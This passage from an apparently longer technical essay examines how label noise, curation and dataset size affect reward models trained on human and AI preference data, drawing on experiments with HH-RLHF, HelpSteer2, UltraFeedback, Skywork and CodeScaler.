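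Systematic error is therefore the stronger reason to collect data carefully, but only if the extra care removes that error. Adding a second annotator, for example, won't correct a bias toward long answers if both annotators share it.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Several researchers have deliberately flipped labels and measured the effect. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the paper calls all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

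Those percentages make the results look better than they are, because a reward model that guesses is already right half the time. A model that was 70% accurate and kept 90% of that would be 63% accurate, losing about a third of its lead over guessing. The worst case was Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which would have ended at about 55% if it also started from 70%.

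The ranking of responses survives because $p'$ stays above one half whenever $p$ does. What shrinks is the gap between their scores.

| Score gap with clean labels | With 10% flips | With 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Shen and colleagues observed the same thing: with more flips, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar experiment on HH-RLHF, in which flipping 10% of labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the two responses' scores halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. Wu describes this as losing half the reward signal, but a model that correctly fits flipped labels would also produce a smaller gap, and a smaller gap needn't change which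 response scores higher.

Wu's test of selection gave more worrying results. Each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses, and the model trained on unflipped labels scored the choice. The benefit of selection fell as flips increased and vanished at 50%, yet the noisy models' own scores for their picks kept rising. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the correlation between score and response length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels, so random flips can leave a reward model relying on a superficial feature.

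Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. A reward model with a single feature would show the opposite pattern, because pairs with large gaps have the most influence on its one weight. The result therefore needs to be repeated on other data.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, to 75.7% when half were, and to 53.2% when all were. A random label picks the right winner about half the time, so making half the labels random flips roughly 25% of them, which leaves each near-even comparison with a quarter of its value. The model also made five passes through the data, so it could memorise wrong labels, an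 effect the formula leaves out. Consistently shifting the strength labels did little harm, but that is a much milder error than a preference for longer responses.

All these experiments added errors to labels that already contained some. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random leaves 40% wrong.

Software can sometimes find the flipped labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped 20% of labels in three datasets, then trained a small reward model with a method that ignores examples whose labels don't fit those of similar responses. On HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset in that series, the model explained 31% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 9% for ordinary training. On UltraFeedback the improvement was smaller, from 40% to 46%. The method assumes that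 similar responses deserve similar labels, so it could also discard an unusual but sincere preference.

### How noisy public datasets are

Pan and colleagues also estimated how much noise public datasets already contain. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that trains a classifier on part of a dataset, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags examples where a confident prediction contradicts the label. The last column comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who checked whether a separate reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

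| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged by Cleanlab | Pairs on which a reward model disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% | – |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | 20–30% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | – |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | People | 47.8% | – |

The two methods give very different figures for the same datasets, and neither counts proven errors. When a label is flagged, the classifier or reward model may be wrong, the annotator may have a minority taste, or the two responses may be almost equally good. If most annotators prefer long answers, a classifier trained on their choices learns the same bias. It then leaves the biased labels unflagged and flags labels that correctly favor the short answer.

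HH-RLHF's figure may also count sound comparisons as errors. The dataset has about 160,000 training comparisons, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about two for each comparison, which suggests that they treated every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. Choosing a false explanation of sunsets over a soup recipe would then look like an error because the explanation is bad, even though it is better than the recipe. This could explain much of the difference between HH-RLHF and the datasets that rate each response separately.

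Checks can also miss real errors. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback had a scoring bug, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by reading records months after the release.

Human agreement gives another estimate of the error rate in HH-RLHF. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels are wrong. If both groups made independent errors equally often, each was wrong about 25% of the time. By the formula for near-even pairs, the 160,000 comparisons would be worth between 11,000 and 42,000 clean ones, so HH-RLHF would still contain at least as much information as 10,000 perfect comparisons.

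### Small datasets that did well

Random error therefore can't easily explain the results that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2*. Their dataset has 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this dataset and on each of three older ones, then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
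|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 beat HH-RLHF by 14.9 points on RewardBench with about a sixteenth as many pairs. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the largest gain from doubling a dataset was 4.7%. Even if every doubling added 4.7 points on RewardBench, HH-RLHF would fall that far behind only if it contained a ninth as much information as HelpSteer2. Each of its comparisons would then carry 1/144 as much information as a clean one. That would require 46% of its labels to be flipped at random, and the agreement figures don't support a rate that high.

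Because performance improves slowly as the dataset grows, collecting fewer comparisons does little harm. Random flips also do little harm, because they have the same effect as shrinking the dataset. At the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured, flipping 35% of the labels would lower performance by less than 4 points. Under the square-root-logarithm law, 12,800 clean comparisons produce a gain only 2% larger than 9,000 do.

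Most of the 14.9 points must come from something other than random error, and several factors could have contributed. HelpSteer2's prompts came mainly from real ChatGPT conversations, and the team sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics and favoured complex requests. The responses came from newer models and were three times as long as HelpSteer's on average. At least three annotators judged each response, compared with one for HelpSteer. The model learned from ratings of five qualities, which Wang and colleagues credit for part of the result. The comparison models used the same training settings instead of settings tuned to their own data.

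The choice of test also matters. HelpSteer2's advantage was largest in Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. HH-RLHF did better in Chat, and HelpSteer2 came last on Prior Sets, an optional part of RewardBench that the overall score leaves out. A modest size and few flagged labels aren't enough, since the original HelpSteer had both and still had the lowest overall score.

Models trained on two other small datasets reached the top of RewardBench in 2024. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model that scored 94.1 using HelpSteer2-Preference, which has 6,766 training pairs. A 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork AI, whose first-generation reward models used 80,000 selected pairs, scored 93.8. The NVIDIA model was more than twice as large, so these scores don't show that 7,000 pairs are as good as 80,000. The Bradley–Terry models that NVIDIA trained on the preference data scored from 91.5 to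 94.1 depending on the training method, a much wider spread than the 0.3 points between the two teams.

Liu and colleagues found that once a model scores about 80 on RewardBench, further gains don't reliably carry over to newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. Careful selection of Skywork's 80,000 pairs did not remove the models' preference for style. On RM-Bench, when style favoured the wrong response, the two models trained on those pairs picked the correct one only 49% and 42% of the time.

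Shen and colleagues suggest, more simply, that some small datasets win because their data match the test. They report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. But at every size they tried, SafeRLHF did best on safety, UltraFeedback on chat, and HH-RLHF on reasoning. A developer who wanted better judgements of reasoning should therefore have chosen HH-RLHF, the larger and noisier set.

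Their third measure, after size and resistance to noise, was how much the two responses in a pair differ. They compared sets of pairs with dissimilar responses to random samples of the same size. These pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

### What checking costs

A careful dataset takes more work than its published size suggests. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. The vendor and NVIDIA together discarded about half of all annotations. Since the final dataset has three ratings for each of 21,362 responses, the team must have collected roughly 128,000 ratings. At one rating per response, that many ratings would have covered about 64,000 pairs, six times as many as the final dataset has, and this doesn't count the work of reviewing.

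The fair rival to 10,000 checked pairs is therefore about 60,000 unchecked ones. If checking multiplies the cost of each pair by $k$ and lowers the flip rate from $e$ to $e_c$, it adds information for near-even pairs only when

$$(1-2e_c)^2 > k\,(1-2e)^2$$

With $k$ at 6 and a 5% error rate after checking, more than 32% of the unchecked labels would have to be wrong for checking to be worthwhile. Random error alone can hardly justify checking at this price. Checking makes more sense if it removes systematic errors, or if good prompts are scarce.

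One cheaper check is to ask annotators to justify their choices, but this may not work, because Wu found that people will defend a choice they never made. In an experiment with 50 participants, the page that asked for a reason sometimes showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. Showing both responses next to the reason box would make such mix-ups easier to notice.

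### Curating the same pool

The best evidence for curation comes from experiments that start with one pool of pairs and vary only how those pairs are checked. Liu and colleagues added unverified public pairs to a starting dataset, then tried different ways of filtering those additions, each of which left fewer pairs. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar examples that people had already checked added a further 0.9 points.

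In this test, a smaller, cleaner dataset beat a larger, noisier one from the same source. However, the people had search engines and AI assistants, and the filter may have changed the mix of prompts as well as the labels.

Liu and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with an early collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. Adding curated pairs kept improving the results, and the largest gains came when the team added the most. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, 1.8% of the collection, already beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

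Producing those 290,000 pairs took eight rounds of human and AI labelling, and the resulting reward models then helped to filter the remaining data. The failure of the 12 million pairs may also be weak evidence about human annotators. The team put all the originally human-labelled pairs through the earlier rounds, so the large number of pairs added later had labels from other sources, mostly AI. Many of those pairs may also have repeated what the model had already learned.

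The final models show that curation doesn't make size irrelevant. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation Skywork, Llama 8B | 80,000 | 69.1 |
| First-generation Skywork, Gemma 27B | 80,000 | 71.2 |
| Second generation, Qwen3 8B | 26 million, curated | 79.3 |
| Second generation, Llama 8B | 26 million, curated | 85.8 |
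| Second generation, Llama 8B | The same, plus discarded pairs reversed | 88.6 |

With Llama 8B, moving from the 80,000 selected pairs to the 26 million curated ones added 16.7 points. Better labels and wider coverage may explain part of that gain, and public pairs from more than 40 sources could also overlap with public benchmarks. The two second-generation models trained on 26 million pairs differ by 6.5 points because of their base models alone. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hundred thousand good comparisons are enough.

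The last row is the clearest sign of wrong labels. Liu and colleagues took pairs that their filters had removed, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained on them as well. Random labels would have been just as useless after the swap. Because the swap helped, more than half of those labels were probably wrong, at least by the standard of the benchmarks.

Djuhera and colleagues found a similar result for policies with UltraMix, which they assembled from five DPO datasets. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five, yet it beat TuluDPO on all eight models they tested. The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks for the two main models.

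| DPO data | Pairs | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | About 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, strict filter | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With some average-quality prompts | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Coverage seems to have mattered more than strict filtering, which on its own barely helped Llama and did slightly worse than TuluDPO on two of the six other models. About 90% of Llama's final advantage came from 20,000 pairs that the researchers added back, including 3,000 whose prompts their quality filter had rejected.

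UltraMix also differs from TuluDPO in more than label noise. It includes pairs from four other datasets, so it has prompts that TuluDPO lacks. Its filter also required the chosen response to score well with a reward model trained on other preference data. This selects better answers as well as more reliable labels, and it brings in whatever that reward model had learned. The comparison supports the whole recipe, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from having fewer label errors.

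### Whether a small set can cover enough

A small dataset can train a reward model to judge subjects it barely covers if the base model already understands them. HelpSteer2 excluded prompts with code snippets because its annotators weren't programmers, but the reward model trained on it still scored 90.7 on Reasoning, which tests both code and mathematics. The same base model scored only 65.6 when trained on HH-RLHF and 54.9 when trained on HelpSteer, so the base model's knowledge isn't enough without suitable preference data.

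A small dataset has its best chance in a specialist field, where there is less to cover. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (*CodeScaler*, 2026) built a reward model for programming from 24,000 problems with verified tests. They used solutions that passed every test as the chosen responses and the rest as the rejected ones. They then used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and compared it with the second-generation Skywork model of the same size.

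| Reward for training the policy | Average on four coding tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.0 |
| Skywork, 26 million general pairs | 29.3 |
| Skywork, with CodeScaler's safeguards | 32.0 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 |

The safeguards, which give invalid code the lowest reward, explain some of the difference, but CodeScaler still leads by 6.6 points when both use them. Reliable labels seem to be part of the reason. When Zhu and colleagues built the reward model from a synthetic collection with less reliable tests, the policies trained with it scored 0.7 to 4.4 points lower on three coding benchmarks. Accepting solutions that passed only 70% of the tests lowered the average by 0.6 points, though it raised two of the four scores.

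CodeScaler's small dataset may not fully explain its results. It scored 96.4 on the safety part of RM-Bench, almost the same as Skywork's 96.5, although its preference data contained only code. That would be surprising unless it started from a model with general preference training. If so, the 24,000 problems supplemented a large dataset rather than replacing one. Their labels also came from running programs, which is far more reliable than asking people to judge subjective writing.

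### Where ten thousand to a hundred thousand comes from

No experiment has shown that the best dataset size lies between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. That range mostly reflects what well-known projects collected, from HelpSteer2's 10,000 pairs to the 80,000 behind the first Skywork models, with Stiennon and colleagues, InstructGPT and HelpSteer3 in between. Budgets explain much of the range. At $10 a comparison, datasets of this size cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and Lambert's example of a small contract falls in the middle.

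Some measurements suggest that adding more comparisons brings diminishing returns. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 10–25% of HH-RLHF, or roughly 16,000 to 40,000 comparisons, reached more than 95% of the accuracy it got from the full set. With SafeRLHF, a much smaller dataset, the model needed at least half of the data to pass 95% of its full-set accuracy. But a model can score well on a dataset's own held-out comparisons by learning patterns specific to that dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would judge responses to new kinds of prompt.

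A narrow task may need fewer than ten thousand comparisons, as it did when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts cheerfully. A general assistant can easily need more than ten thousand. Spread evenly over 12 tasks in 10 languages, ten thousand comparisons leave about 83 for each combination, which is too few to learn preferences that differ between combinations unless the base model generalises well. A developer who collects ten thousand fresh comparisons each time the policy changes would also need a hundred thousand for ten rounds.

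More data than this range can still help when a developer can curate at scale. Liu and colleagues still saw gains from adding millions of pairs, though people had checked only a small part of them. No dataset size corrects a bias that annotators share, since a careful annotator who likes bullet points will still choose the response that has them.
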